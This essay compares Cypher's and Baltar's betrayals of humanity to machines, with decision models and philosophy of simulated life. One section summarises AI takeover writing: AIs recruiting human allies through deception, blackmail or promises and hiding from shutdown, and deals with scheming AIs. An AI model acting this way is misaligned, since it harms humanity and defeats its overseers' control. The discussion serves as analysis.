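# Cypher and Gaius Baltar: betraying humanity to machines for comfort and desire

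## The two stories and the question they raise

Cypher and Gaius Baltar are fictional characters who help machines against humans, and neither does it out of sympathy for the machines. Cypher, played by Joe Pantoliano, belongs to a small band of rebels in *The Matrix* (1999), a science fiction film by Lana and Lilly Wachowski. He betrays his captain in exchange for a pleasant life inside a simulation. Baltar, played by James Callis, is a famous scientist in the remake of *Battlestar Galactica*, a television series that began with a miniseries in December 2003 and ended in 2009. He gives his lover access to secret defence systems without knowing that she is a machine.

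The Wachowskis chose Cypher, a man who misses steak, to help the machines, and Ronald D. Moore, who developed the *Battlestar Galactica* remake, chose Gaius Baltar, a vain man having an affair. They could instead have chosen people who think the machines deserve to win. Whether ordinary selfishness makes a more plausible collaborator than devotion to a cause depends a good deal on what "plausible" means, and also on some details of the two plots.

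### The Matrix

The film opens in what looks like 1999. Thomas Anderson, a programmer who hacks under the name Neo, learns from a rebel captain called Morpheus that the real year is nearer 2199 and that the city around him is a simulation. In Scraps from the Loft's *The Matrix (1999)*, an unofficial transcript, Morpheus tells him what he knows of the history. People created artificial intelligence early in the twenty-first century and a war followed, though he admits nobody knows who struck first. Humans darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, so the machines turned to human bodies for energy. They now grow people in enormous fields, feed them intravenously and occupy their minds with the Matrix, a shared simulation of life at the end of the twentieth century. Billions of people live in it without suspecting anything.

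A few people have escaped the Matrix. Morpheus's hovercraft, the *Nebuchadnezzar*, carries nine people once Neo joins. Seven of them began life inside the Matrix. The other two, the brothers Tank and Dozer, come from Zion, the last human city, deep underground where the earth is still warm. The crew broadcast a pirate signal that lets them re-enter the simulation, where they can bend some of its rules. Anyone who dies inside also dies outside. The ship is cold, and the crew eat protein gruel.

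The rebels' worst danger inside the simulation is the Agents, programs that police the Matrix disguised as government officers. An Agent can take over anyone the rebels have not yet freed, which makes every passer-by a possible enemy. Morpheus tells Neo that everyone who has stood and fought an Agent has died, so the crew survive by hiding and running.

Cypher has been out of the Matrix for nine years and regrets leaving. He is an ordinary crew member, but he takes his turn watching the Matrix from the ship, knows whom Morpheus hopes to recruit next, and goes on missions. Nobody aboard guards against him, even though crew members' bodies lie helpless in their chairs while they are in the Matrix. Only ship captains have the access codes to Zion's central computer, so Cypher offers to deliver his captain, Morpheus, to the Agents. In return, he asks for reinsertion, meaning that the machines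 would reconnect his body to the Matrix and erase his memory of the real world.

### Battlestar Galactica

The humans of *Battlestar Galactica* live on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies, in a society designed to resemble present-day America. In *Series Bible*, his December 2003 guide for the show's writers, Moore describes how the colonists built the Cylons, robots that did dangerous work such as mining and later fought in the colonies' armies. The Cylons became self-aware and rebelled. The war lasted about ten years and ended in an armistice, under which the Cylons left for a world of their own. For the next forty years a human envoy travelled regularly to the space station where the two sides had agreed to meet, but no Cylon came.

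The war also changed what kinds of machine people were willing to use. Because the Cylons had learned to infiltrate computers, the colonists gave up networking, including the internet and wireless communications. They designed their warships, called battlestars, around simple computers that could not exchange data. Over forty quiet years they became less cautious, and by the time the series begins, the Defence Ministry has been putting more capable computer systems back into the fleet.

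Then the Cylons attack the colonies with nuclear weapons. Some Cylons now look human. There are twelve of these models, seven of which exist in many copies, and when a copy dies, its mind passes to a new body. About 50,000 of several billion people survive, most of them aboard civilian ships that happened to be in space. The *Galactica*, an old battlestar whose retirement ceremony was on the day of the attack, escorts them in search of a planet called Earth.

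Baltar has a much higher standing in his world than Cypher does in his. He has his first doctorate by 21, his face appears on magazine covers, and Moore compares his fame to Stephen Hawking's. He considers the rules against computer networks short-sighted, and when the Defence Ministry relaxes them, it recruits him for several top-secret projects. For almost two years he has an affair with a woman who says she works for a company interested in defence contracts. She gives him technical ideas, which he presents to the ministry as his own, and he gives her access to classified information on the colonies' defences. She does not tell him until the morning of the attack that she is Number Six, one of the human-looking Cylon models.

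### What the machines could not get by force

In each plot the machines are already stronger than the people they face, and at a decisive moment they still depend on one man.

The Agents can outfight any rebel, but they have to find one first. Early in the film they arrest Neo, and Agent Smith, who leads them, offers to wipe his criminal record clean if he helps them catch Morpheus. Neo refuses, so they plant a tracking device in his body, which the rebels remove. Neither the arrest nor the device leads the Agents to Morpheus, but Cypher gives them a time and place to trap him. They hope to get the Zion codes from Morpheus, and Tank believes that an Agent with those codes could destroy the city. The plan fails because Morpheus resists interrogation long enough for Neo and Trinity, the ship's second-in-command, to rescue him. In the two sequels of 2003 the machines assault Zion directly, so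 the codes seem to be an easier way in rather than the only one.

The Cylons have plenty of missiles, but they face a fleet of about 120 battlestars, built by people who spent the last war learning to keep Cylons out of their computers. Six overcomes this defense by using Baltar's access to plant backdoors, which are hidden ways around a system's normal security, in the fleet's navigation software. Battlestar Wiki's *Miniseries, Night 1*, a scene-by-scene fan account, describes two fights that show the effect. In one, a squadron of new fighters running Baltar's software meets two Cylon craft, which switch off every human fighter and destroy the squadron. In the other, the *Galactica* sends antique fighters from its own museum, which the Cylons cannot disable electronically, against several Cylon craft. The antiques win, although a nuclear missile hits the ship. The comparison is rough because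 the pilots and the numbers differ, but Baltar's help to the Cylons accounts for most of the difference between the two results.

### Collaborators and their motives

A *collaborator* is a person whose acts help an enemy of their own side, whether or not they know whom they are helping. This definition is wider than everyday usage, which tends to imply knowledge. It includes the police who try to arrest Trinity at the start of *The Matrix*, even though they think Smith is a government officer. It excludes a person whom an Agent has taken over, because the acts are then the Agent's.

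A *witting* collaborator knows who benefits from the help, as Cypher does when he settles terms with Smith over dinner. Baltar is an *unwitting* collaborator because he believes he is helping a company until the bombs are about to fall. He still had reason to think he was breaking the law, since Six had told him that their affair was probably illegal. According to Moore, the secrecy was part of its appeal.

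An *insider* is someone whose position gives them access that an outsider would have to break in to get. Cypher and Baltar are both insiders. Tank is one too, but he never collaborates, even though he runs the controls of the *Nebuchadnezzar* while the others are in the Matrix and has at least as much opportunity as Cypher to hurt them. The police lieutenant collaborates without any inside access to the rebels.

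The motives that matter most for comparing the two men with a believer are these:

- The *comfort motive* is the wish to escape hardship and live pleasantly. Cypher is sick of the cold and the gruel, and he asks to wake up rich.
- The *desire motive* is the wish for a particular person, and for the admiration that person gives. Baltar wants Six, who seems to understand him as no other woman has.
- The *ideological motive* is the belief that the enemy's cause is right or its victory good. Neither man has it. A rebel would have it if he heard Smith call humanity a disease and the machines its cure, agreed, and handed over Morpheus for that reason.

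For this question, comfort and desire both count as selfish motives. Other motives are possible, since the lieutenant acts out of duty, and people also help enemies out of fear. Both men also have mixed motives. Cypher hates Morpheus as well as the food, and Baltar gets professional credit from Six as well as sex. "Comfort" and "desire" refer to the motive that seems to matter most to each man.

### Three senses of "plausible"

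A collaborator may be *believable in a story*, meaning that the audience accepts that this character would do this thing. Battlestar Wiki quotes Michael Rymer, who directed the miniseries, calling Six's use of sex to extract military information "very believable", and he mostly meant it in this sense. His reason was that there had been many real scandals in which people traded military secrets for sex. Those scandals help explain why the plot convinces, but a handful of notorious cases can make a plot feel familiar without showing how common such trades are.

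A motive may be *intelligible as a person's reason*, meaning that someone else can follow the reasoning from that person's point of view. Cypher's motive is intelligible in this sense if his bargain makes sense given what he wants and what he believes the machines will do for him. A viewer can understand the bargain in this way and still find him contemptible.

A kind of collaborator may instead be *likely in the world*. This is a question about frequency, and answering it requires counts of real people and their motives, including people who had the same access and temptation but did nothing. These people are much harder to count than the ones who were caught.

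Cypher's own ship shows how far the last two senses can come apart. His complaint is very easy to understand, and after nine years of cold and bad food plenty of people would at least be tempted. Yet all nine people aboard eat the same gruel, and eight of them do not sell anybody. Knowing exactly why Cypher did it gives no idea of how many others in his position would. (One in nine is no estimate either, since the screenwriters put a traitor aboard because they wanted a betrayal.)

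A motive that few people have can still be quite likely to produce a collaborator somewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one insider in a thousand would accept Cypher's terms, and that the enemy makes the offer to a thousand insiders who decide independently. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. This only works if the enemy can be refused several hundred times without giving itself away. Smith could at least risk a refusal from Neo, who woke up at home afterwards and took the interview for a nightmare.

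## Cypher's bargain with Agent Smith

Agent Smith already has an informant when he offers Neo a clean record. *The Matrix* opens with a phone call in which Cypher and Trinity talk about Neo, whom the crew have been watching. Trinity hears a noise and asks whether the line is clean, and Cypher tells her it is. Moments later the police burst into her hotel room, Agents follow, and she barely gets away. In Scraps from the Loft's transcript, an Agent then says that "the informant is real" and that they have the name of the rebels' next target, Neo. Filmsite's scene-by-scene account identifies the informant as Cypher. The film never shows how he first approached the Agents, but before the scene in which he negotiates his reward, he has already given them information they could check, and Trinity has nearly died.

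### The drink and the dinner

One night, after Neo has joined the ship, he startles Cypher, who is alone at the screens watching the Matrix as scrolling code. Cypher pours him some of Dozer's home-made alcohol, which he says is good for degreasing engines and killing brain cells. He guesses that Neo is wondering why he didn't take the blue pill, as Cypher himself has since he arrived. Before freeing Neo, Morpheus had offered him a red pill, which started the process of waking him up, and a blue one, which would have sent him home to believe whatever he liked. Cypher chose the red pill nine years ago. Sounding like a veteran grumbling to a newcomer, he asks if Morpheus has explained why Neo is there, pities him for having to save the world, and sensibly advises him to run if he ever sees an Agent.

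In the next scene Cypher eats steak with Smith, who calls him Mr. Reagan, in an expensive restaurant inside the Matrix. Cypher says he knows the steak does not exist, and that nine years have taught him that "ignorance is bliss".

Cypher wants the machines to put his body back in a power plant and reconnect him to the Matrix. He wants to remember nothing and to be rich and important, "like an actor". Smith agrees to all of it and asks for the Zion access codes in return. Cypher answers that he has already told Smith he doesn't know them, so the two must have talked before, and offers to hand over the man who does.

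Cypher therefore has to deliver a prisoner, leaving Smith to extract the codes. Neither mentions the rest of the crew, and they agree on no date or guarantee for Cypher's reward.

Some viewers object that the dinner could not have taken place. A rebel who enters the Matrix normally needs an operator, a crew member who stays aboard to connect them and arrange a telephone line for their exit. WhatCulture's *10 Short Sentences That Ruin Major Films* points out that Cypher is the only person awake, so nobody could have done this for him. According to Cheat Sheet, which credits the film site Screen Rant, the Wachowskis explained in a live chat during a 1999 screening that Cypher was writing code to enter and leave automatically. Neo walked in while he was writing it, which is why Cypher switched off a screen in a panic before offering Neo a drink.

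The report is second-hand and nothing in the film's dialogue confirms it, but it fits the scene and would explain the missing operator. It also makes the betrayal look more deliberate, since Cypher would have written the software that got him to the restaurant beforehand.

The studio wanted to cut the restaurant scene. Pantoliano recalls in Inverse's *Joe Pantoliano Reflects on Making The Matrix* that everybody fought for it, above all Keanu Reeves, who played Neo. Without it, the audience would first learn of the bargain when Cypher is already killing people, and would have much less chance to sympathise with him.

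### The ambush and the killings

Morpheus takes Neo into the Matrix to meet the Oracle, a seer who advises the rebels. Cypher goes with them and gets rid of his phone on the way. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *THE MATRIX At 20* (2019) notes that this gives the Agents the group's location. Before the rebels return to the hotel where they entered the Matrix, the machines alter the building and cut the phone line the rebels need to leave. Mouse, the youngest of the crew, dies there. The others climb down inside the walls until Smith finds them. Morpheus attacks him so that Trinity can get Neo away, and the Agents capture Morpheus.

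Cypher slips away from the others and phones Tank, claims that a car accident saved him, and asks for a quick exit, so he reaches the ship first. There he shoots Tank and Dozer with a lightning gun, killing Dozer. Trinity, who is stuck in a repair shop with Neo, Apoc and Switch, rings the ship to find out why the line out has gone dead, and Cypher answers instead of Tank. He talks to her while he pulls out the plugs that connect her friends' minds to their bodies. Apoc and then Switch drop dead in front of her. Cypher is about to unplug Neo when Tank, who was only wounded, kills him with the same gun.

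Shmoop's *Cypher (Joe Pantoliano)* argues that Cypher had to kill the whole crew to keep Morpheus alive for interrogation. This seems right for Tank and Dozer. When Tank learns that the Agents are breaking into Morpheus's mind, he prepares to unplug him before they get the codes, and the Agents expect the rebels to do this once their insider fails. Anyone awake on the ship could have ended the bargain this way, so Cypher had to shoot the two brothers to keep his side of it. The deaths of Apoc and Switch are harder to explain, because without an operator they could not have left the Matrix to reach Morpheus's body. Cypher kills them anyway, and before killing Switch he suggests that Trinity tell her anything important.

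### What Cypher says he wants

Most of Cypher's reasons come out during that phone call, some of them addressed to Morpheus's unconscious body. Across the whole film he voices these:

- *Fatigue.* "I'm tired of this war."
- *Cold and bad food.* He is sick of "being cold, eating the same goddamn goop".
- *Taking orders.* "All I do is what he tells me to do."
- *Deception.* "He lied to us, Trinity. He tricked us."
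- *Unreturned love.* He tells Trinity that for a long time "I thought I was in love with you".
- *Disbelief in Neo.* Morpheus thinks Neo is the One, a saviour whose coming the Oracle foretold. Cypher asks "how can he be The One if he's dead?" and reaches for the plug.
- *Wealth and status.* "I want to be rich."
- *Revenge.* He wishes he could walk in as the Agents break Morpheus, so that "you'd know it was me".

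A desire for comfort explains Cypher's complaints about fatigue, cold and food, and his request for money. It only partly explains his complaint about taking orders. The rich actor he asks to become would presumably take fewer orders than a crewman, but Cypher especially resents obeying Morpheus.

Cypher's charge that Morpheus deceived the crew is a complaint about consent, and it has some merit. Morpheus promises Neo "the truth, nothing more" but doesn't mention that Neo will live on a cold ship and eat gruel. The rebels have a rule against freeing people past a certain age, because their minds have trouble letting go, and Morpheus later apologises to Neo for breaking it. Trinity replies to Cypher that Morpheus set them free.

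Reinsertion would not give Cypher Trinity either; it would only make him forget that he had wanted her. His disbelief in Neo affects how he values the other things, though it is not itself a desire. If Neo is just another man whom the Agents will kill, Cypher can expect the war and the gruel to continue with no end in sight.

WhatCulture's *10 Amazing Character Moments In The Matrix Trilogy* lists Cypher's motives as resentment of Morpheus, jealousy of Neo and disdain for life aboard the ship, without ranking them. The restaurant scene helps somewhat to rank them, because Cypher can ask for anything he likes there. He doesn't ask for Morpheus to suffer or for a simulated Trinity. He also asks to forget everything, and a man who mainly wanted revenge would surely want to remember it. So he seems to betray Morpheus for comfort, though spite has a lot to do with how he treats the people he kills.

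### Pantoliano's defence

Pantoliano often argues with fans who call Cypher a traitor. "Who wouldn't take that deal?" he asks in CinemaBlend's *How The Matrix's Joe Pantoliano Defends Cypher's Betrayal*. He says Cypher has made a terrible mistake, loves a woman who wants somebody else, and has already seen six or seven supposed Ones come and go. The deal would let him choose a new self and career and remember nothing. Speaking as Cypher, Pantoliano says that for such a deal, "I'd betray anybody, I'd kill anybody."

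Bleeding Cool's *The Matrix Actor Defends His Character's Duplicity in the First Film* reports an AV Club interview in which Joe Pantoliano, who played Cypher, calls him "the most human" of the crew because he had doubts while the others followed their leader blindly. Pantoliano also says the amnesia Cypher requests would spare him from remembering that he murdered people he loved, a reason Cypher never mentions at dinner with Smith.

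Some of this goes beyond the film. Nobody in it mentions six dead predecessors, although Cypher warns Trinity in the opening call that they are going to get Neo killed. Pantoliano is also hardly neutral. He sees arguing for his characters as part of an actor's job, and /Film's *The Wachowskis Lied To One Of The Matrix's Stars* reports that he phoned the directors to ask them to spare Cypher.

Several critics partly agree with Cypher. Den of Geek's *The Matrix* (2016) suggests that he may be the most human character in the film. He is neither a leader nor a chosen one, and even if the humans win, they inherit a ruined planet and generations of hunger. The article doesn't condone his treachery but encourages viewers to understand it. It also mentions the Cypherites, a group in the sequel video game *The Matrix Online* who are trying to be reinserted into the Matrix.

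Others judge Cypher harshly. Birth.Movies.Death. describes him as a coward who fights only for his own comfort and takes direct action only when he believes everyone who could stop him is dead or helpless. It contrasts him with Neo, who is ready to face the Agents alone to save Morpheus. Shmoop objects that by handing over the route to the codes, Cypher is in effect selling the life of every free human being.

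The two camps are partly judging different things. The wish to return to the Matrix is separate from the harm Cypher does to get there. The Wachowskis seem to have shared the wish, or joked that they did. *Q&A RELOADED* (2003), a blog post of extracts from a 1999 online chat with fans, has them answering "Blue pill" when asked what they would choose in Neo's place. Taking the blue pill harms nobody else, whereas Cypher's betrayal kills at least Dozer, Mouse, Apoc and Switch, with Morpheus and Zion meant to follow. Pantoliano's question makes the motive understandable, but it would be a much better argument about how many people would act on it if the deal involved only the steak.

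### What Smith's promise is worth

Birth.Movies.Death. also observes that Cypher never considers whether the Agents are deceiving him, though he has good reason to. He has to betray Morpheus first, because he has asked for his memories to be erased and could not do it afterward. No court or third party can make the machines keep their side of the bargain. If they return him to the Matrix as a poor man instead of a rich one, he cannot complain, because he will not remember what they promised.

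Cypher's only protection is that, until the machines come for him, he is sitting next to Morpheus's body and could end the interrogation by unplugging it. He never mentions this to Smith, and it would be worthless once the machines had the codes or he was back in a pod.

The machines probably don't need to keep their promise to Cypher to attract future informants, because if the codes lead to the end of Zion, there will be no rebels left to recruit. If Smith gets what he wants, he won't be there to make sure Cypher is rewarded either. He tells Morpheus that he hates the Matrix and that once Zion is destroyed he has no need to stay.

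The machines could keep Smith's promise very easily. They already keep billions of people in pods, Cypher's body would give them a little more power, and his wealth would be simulated. Smith would say "whatever you want" whether or not he meant it, so his quick agreement is little evidence of his honesty. But because the promise would be so easy to keep, it is at least not absurd for Cypher to believe it.

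It is less clear that the machines can do it. Trinity tells Cypher that he can't go back, and Morpheus tells Neo the same. (In the 2021 sequel, *The Matrix Resurrections*, Neo is living in the Matrix again with his memories suppressed, so they probably can, but Cypher had only Smith's word for it.)

How good the promise has to be depends on what Cypher would give up by refusing. Let life aboard be worth *V* to him, reinsertion *R* and death 0, and let *p* be the chance that the machines pay. If he refuses, he keeps *V*. If he accepts, he gets *R* with probability *p* and otherwise dies, so on average the gamble is worth *p* × *R*. Looking only at his own interests, he should accept when

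*p* × *R* > *V*, or in other words *p* > *V*/*R*.

Suppose that the promised reward, *R*, is worth 15 to Cypher. If life aboard the ship is tolerable and worth 5, he needs a better than one in three chance that Smith will keep his promise. If he is miserable and that life is worth only 1.5, he needs only a better than one in ten chance. Smith is equally honest in both cases, but Cypher has less to lose by trusting him in the second. A recruiter whose promises are hard to believe will therefore have the most success with miserable people.

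If Pantoliano is right about the guilt, the amnesia lets Cypher accept a less reliable promise, though it also prevents him from ever complaining if that promise is broken. Suppose, in the same calculation, that remembering the murders would reduce the value of his new life by 5, to 10. With *V* at 5, he would need a one in two chance of payment if he remembered them, but only a one in three chance if he forgot.

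The example also favors Cypher by counting only his interests and assuming he survives to receive his reward. If his chance of surviving the betrayal is only one half, each threshold doubles, to two in three for the tolerable life and one in five for the miserable one. He probably overestimated his chance of survival, since he overlooked Tank.

### Promises from AI to human allies

Writers on the risk of an AI takeover have imagined offers much like Smith's. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could win without being smarter than people. He estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about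 a year. Humans could still switch off the servers, so Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent or buy property for the AIs where they would be safe from shutdown.

He lists several ways to recruit these allies, including manipulation, deception, blackmail and "genuine promises". The promise is that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their friends better.

The human allies in Karnofsky's scenario are better placed than Cypher in one respect, because they could receive valuable inventions or instructions for making money along the way and stop helping if these stopped coming. Cypher gets only a dinner in advance. But the promise of better treatment after the takeover has the same defects as Smith's, since it comes due when the AIs no longer need the ally and no human institution can enforce it. Although Karnofsky can stipulate that the promise is genuine, the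 person hearing it can't assume so, because a lying AI would say the same thing.

Most potential allies have more to lose than Cypher does. Suppose the AIs offer a life worth 12 to someone whose current life is worth 10. By the same rule, this person needs a chance above five in six that the AIs will keep their promise, which requires a lot of trust. Now suppose the person believes that the AIs have a 70 percent chance of winning with or without their help, and that people who refused will then get 0. Refusing is now worth only 3, so a chance above one in four is enough. The AIs may therefore recruit more people by claiming they will probably win than by promising good treatment. Cypher's disbelief in Neo has a similar effect on him, because it makes staying loyal look pointless.

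Since 2025 much of the discussion has turned to the reverse case, in which humans make the promises. *Making deals with early schemers*, a forum post, considers paying a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers', to help prevent takeovers by more dangerous systems built later. The AI would have to be too weak to have a good chance of taking over by itself. A more powerful one might ignore the offer and try to take over, so the post says humans might have to promise it something huge, and even more because it could not be sure they would pay. In the example above, that means raising *R* so that a smaller *p* is enough. A comment on the post adds that an AI will by default forget the negotiation while the humans keep whatever they learned from it. The AI would then be in roughly the same position as Cypher after his memory was erased, and the commenter thinks the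 company should promise compensation for this.

Researchers have tried a small deal of this kind. Transformer's 2026 article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, instead of deceiving the experimenters. In some versions, an objection came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of the model's choice. When offered the deal, Claude took it more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money made no more difference than a chance to take the objection straight to Fish, so the result is poor evidence that payment changes what a model does. Paying may still have been worthwhile, because researchers could cite a record of kept promises when making later offers.

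Such a record would matter because developers have a reason to bluff. Alexa Pan, also of Redwood, tells Transformer that developers are especially tempted to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, which should make the AIs wary of any offer. Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton propose that AI companies attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and compensate models they have deceived during safety tests. Smith offers Cypher no comparable assurance, and Cypher doesn't ask for one.

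Someone can make a promise honestly and still be unable to keep it. A comment on *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* raises the concern that AI companies cannot come close to guaranteeing how anyone will treat today's models in the long term, and that such promises might damage the credibility of human promises in general. An AI recruiting human allies would have the same problem. Transformer notes that it is unclear whether a deal with one copy of a model binds the others, and a human ally would want to know that before relying on what one copy had said about life after the takeover.

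A plan to seize power also makes the planner's promises harder to trust. *Why do they collude with each other* discusses whether scheming AIs would sooner ally with one another or with a group of humans. One participant points out that an AI that sets out to break the law and lie to humans makes its promises to other AIs less credible. Humans have at least as much reason to doubt its promises, since it is lying to them. Such an AI would probably have to pay comfortable people in advance, and could rely on promises only with people who were already desperate or who thought it was going to win anyway.

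## Whether the simulated life would be worth having

If Smith keeps his promise, Cypher will wake up in the Matrix rich, famous and unaware that it is a simulation. Whether that would be a good life is close to a question that Robert Nozick (1974) asked 25 years before the film. *The Experience Machine*, a passage of his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, imagines a device that stimulates the brain so that people seem to write a great novel or make a friend while they float in a tank. They choose their experiences from a library, two years' worth at a time, and in the tank they believe the experiences are real. Nozick asks whether you should plug in for life, and he expects most people to refuse.

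If only the way a life feels from the inside mattered, refusing would make no sense. Nozick offers three reasons for it:

- People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
- They want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor witty, and Nozick calls plugging in "a kind of suicide".
- They want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can make.

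Nozick then imagines better machines. One would turn its users into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and another would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He still finds these disturbing, because the machines would be living people's lives for them.

### How Cypher's case differs

Much of Nozick's case against the experience machine doesn't apply to the Matrix. Christopher Grau (2005) points out in *Philosophy and the Matrix* that people in Nozick's machine seem to receive their experiences passively, whereas people in the Matrix can still make decisions. As an actor, Cypher would really choose his roles. He would also have a character, which would show in how he treated other people. Only Nozick's third reason fully applies, since machines built everything Cypher would see.

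In a second version of the experience machine thought experiment, from 1989, Nozick says one distressing thing about the machine is that each user is alone in an illusion. He thinks it might be less objectionable if everyone floated in the same tank and shared the illusion, though he would still object.

The 1989 version also sets aside "extremely dire alternatives" such as a life of torture. Nozick asks whether the machine would provide the very best life. Cypher only has to decide whether the Matrix is better than the *Nebuchadnezzar*, so he could agree with everything Nozick says about the best life and still prefer the Matrix. Nozick also has friendly and trustworthy aliens supply the machines, and Cypher can't assume the Agents are either.

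Nozick quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. Mill's reason was that the fool knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. Cypher has lived both inside and outside the Matrix, and he chooses the fool's side. But six other people on the ship also grew up in the Matrix, and none of them approaches the Agents, so people who have experienced both lives disagree about which is better.

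### Whether he is making a mistake

Erion and Smith (2002), in *In Defense of Truth*, argue that Cypher chooses a life of pleasure alone, that this makes sense only if hedonism is true, and that Nozick's experience machine shows hedonism to be false. Hedonism is the doctrine that pleasure is the only thing valuable for its own sake. The second step is weak because a person can value the truth and still give some of it up to escape a miserable life, just as someone who values old friends may still move abroad for work. Cypher also wants to be important, which depends on what other people think of him, and the Matrix contains billions of real people.

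Charles Griswold's essay *Happiness and Cypher's Choice* (2002) distinguishes happiness from contentment. A contented person feels no lack, but a happy person must also be right, on reflection, about how their life is going. Once back in the Matrix, Cypher would be wrong about that, so he could be content at most. The Blog of the APA's *Happiness and Ignorance* (2018) takes the opposite view, that happiness based on false beliefs is still real happiness. It adds that everyone's satisfaction depends partly on ignorance, for instance of what friends say in private or of an undiagnosed illness.

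Some of this dispute is about the word "happiness". The more substantial premise is that Cypher would be badly wrong about his life, and David Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, gives a reason to doubt it. His argument concerns people who have always lived in a simulation:

1. If I have always been in a simulation, then physical processes are computations underneath, my mind sits outside physical space and interacts with it, and someone outside designed the whole thing.
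2. None of this would mean that there are no tables or hands, any more than quantum mechanics does. It would be a discovery about what they consist of.
3. So if I have always been in a simulation, my tables and hands are real, and most of my ordinary beliefs are true.

Applying this to Cypher takes some care, because he has left the Matrix. Chalmers considers a man who has spent most of his life outside a simulation and was hooked up to one only yesterday. If this man believes he is in a Las Vegas casino, he is wrong, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the city outside. Cypher, by contrast, learned the word "steak" inside the Matrix and has presumably never seen a cow anywhere else. By Chalmers's reasoning, he may well be wrong when he tells Smith that the steak doesn't exist, just as Chalmers thinks the child is wrong to tell Neo "There is no spoon."

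Chalmers also considers a person who has just been created, with memories, in a new simulation. This person's beliefs about the present are mostly true, but their beliefs about the past are mostly false. If the machines give Cypher a ready-made career, he will be in much the same position. His house and his fans will be real, but he will never have made the films he remembers making.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that the simulation covers a whole world, down to the last particle. The machines in the film rewrite a building while the crew are inside it, so their simulation may be much cruder. Chalmers thinks a cruder simulation would make some beliefs false, such as those about the distant past or the smallest particles, but a steak on a plate would still be real. He treats value as a separate question, and a person could eat real steak and still have a bad life. *The Simulation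 Hypothesis*, a later piece by Chalmers, lists "We can live a good life in a simulation" as its own thesis.

The philosopher James Pryor thinks the trouble with the Matrix is political. The argument of Pryor, in *What's So Bad About Living in the Matrix*, goes roughly like this:

1. People want to be in charge of their own lives, and not just to feel as if they are.
2. Being in charge means the same thing inside the Matrix as outside, so a simulated version is no substitute.
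3. The machines are in charge of everyone in the Matrix. They keep it at the end of the twentieth century, so they presumably reset it from time to time and wipe out any lasting social change. They would probably also sabotage anyone in there who tried to build artificial intelligence.
4. So people in the Matrix lack something they want, whether or not they know it.

Pryor cares much less about the energy farming, since the machines may be taking energy that nobody was using. He says that without the enslavement, life in the Matrix might not be so bad.

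This seems the best account of what is wrong with the Matrix for humanity. It is less convincing about Cypher, because the first premise may not apply to him much. Pryor allows that people in the Matrix can achieve small ambitions, and one of his two examples is becoming a famous actor. Cypher has no plans to reform society. He doesn't feel in charge of his life on the ship either, and complains that he only does what Morpheus tells him. Still, he can argue with Morpheus, whereas in the Matrix he would not know that the machines that own him exist.

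Pryor tries to show that most people care about more than their experiences. He offers his students $10 if they agree to have their friends mock them in secret and a hypnotist make them forget the arrangement. At least 95 percent refuse. This is a classroom poll with a very small bribe, so it shows only that the students put some value on what really happens. Pryor admits that he can't say how much, and that for Cypher the real world may be too nasty.

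A defender of Cypher could reply that people only think they value reality because it is usually how they get pleasant experiences. Grau answers with the philosopher Peter Unger's example of people who buy life insurance for their families, although they won't be around to enjoy the result. If that is reasonable, Grau sees no reason why wanting to live in the real world shouldn't be. He would ask anyone who demands further justification what justifies caring only about pleasant experience. He suggests judging a person's values by whether they fit together.

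This defends the people who refuse the machine, but it doesn't show that Cypher is wrong to choose it. His own values don't quite fit together, though. He is furious that Morpheus tricked him, yet he asks the machines to deceive him for the rest of his life. He also wants Morpheus to know who betrayed him. Someone who cared only about his own experiences wouldn't care what Morpheus knew, unless he enjoyed watching him find out. Cypher could answer that he minds the trick only because it left him eating gruel, which would remove some of the inconsistency.

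### Who wakes up in the Matrix

Cypher's request to remember nothing raises a separate problem, which is whether the man who gets the money would be Cypher.

On a body-based account of personal identity, the person living the simulated life would be Cypher with amnesia, because the machines would put the same living body, with the same brain, back in a pod.

On a memory-based account, which goes back to John Locke, a person extends only as far back as their consciousness can reach. Whether the man who wakes is still Cypher then depends on what the machines erase. If they remove only the nine years on the ship, he will remember being Mr. Reagan before the red pill. He won't remember making the deal, so Locke would apparently say he didn't make it. Later versions of the theory allow indirect links, so he and Cypher may be the same person because both remember being the young Reagan. But if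 the machines also replace Reagan's past with an actor's, hardly anything will connect the two men except perhaps temperament and tastes, and Nozick's phrase about suicide will be nearly literal.

Bernard Williams's *The Self and the Future* (1970) contains a good test of these accounts. In it, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after wiping your memory. Most people would still dread the torture as their own. If it makes sense for Cypher to dread pain after a memory wipe, it should make equal sense for him to look forward to dinner after one.

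Pryor has a friendlier case, in which someone will erase your memory tomorrow and send you to a colony, but today you can spend your savings on improving your life there, for example on an apartment without cockroaches. Pryor thinks most people he knows would pay extra for real friends in the colony instead of programs that convincingly imitate them, even if that meant living with more cockroaches. So they seem to care about the person who wakes up there. But people also pay for someone else's future, as in Unger's example of life insurance, so paying for the apartment doesn't prove that you expect to be the one living in it.

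Cypher has to decide how much he cares about the man in the pod, even if he leaves the metaphysics unsettled. In the earlier example, reinsertion was worth 15 to him with amnesia and 10 if he remembered the murders. Suppose he cares about the man who wakes only a fraction *w* as much as he cares about himself. Amnesia is then worth having only if 15*w* is more than 10, so *w* must be above two-thirds. If *w* is one half, reinsertion with amnesia is worth 7.5. Since life on the ship is worth 5, he then needs a two in three chance that Smith will keep his side of the deal, instead of the one in three he needed before.

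At *w* = 0 the bargain is no longer selfish in any useful sense. Cypher would be killing his friends to make a stranger rich, and would get only an end to the cold for himself. He obviously doesn't see it that way, since he means himself when he says "I want to be rich".

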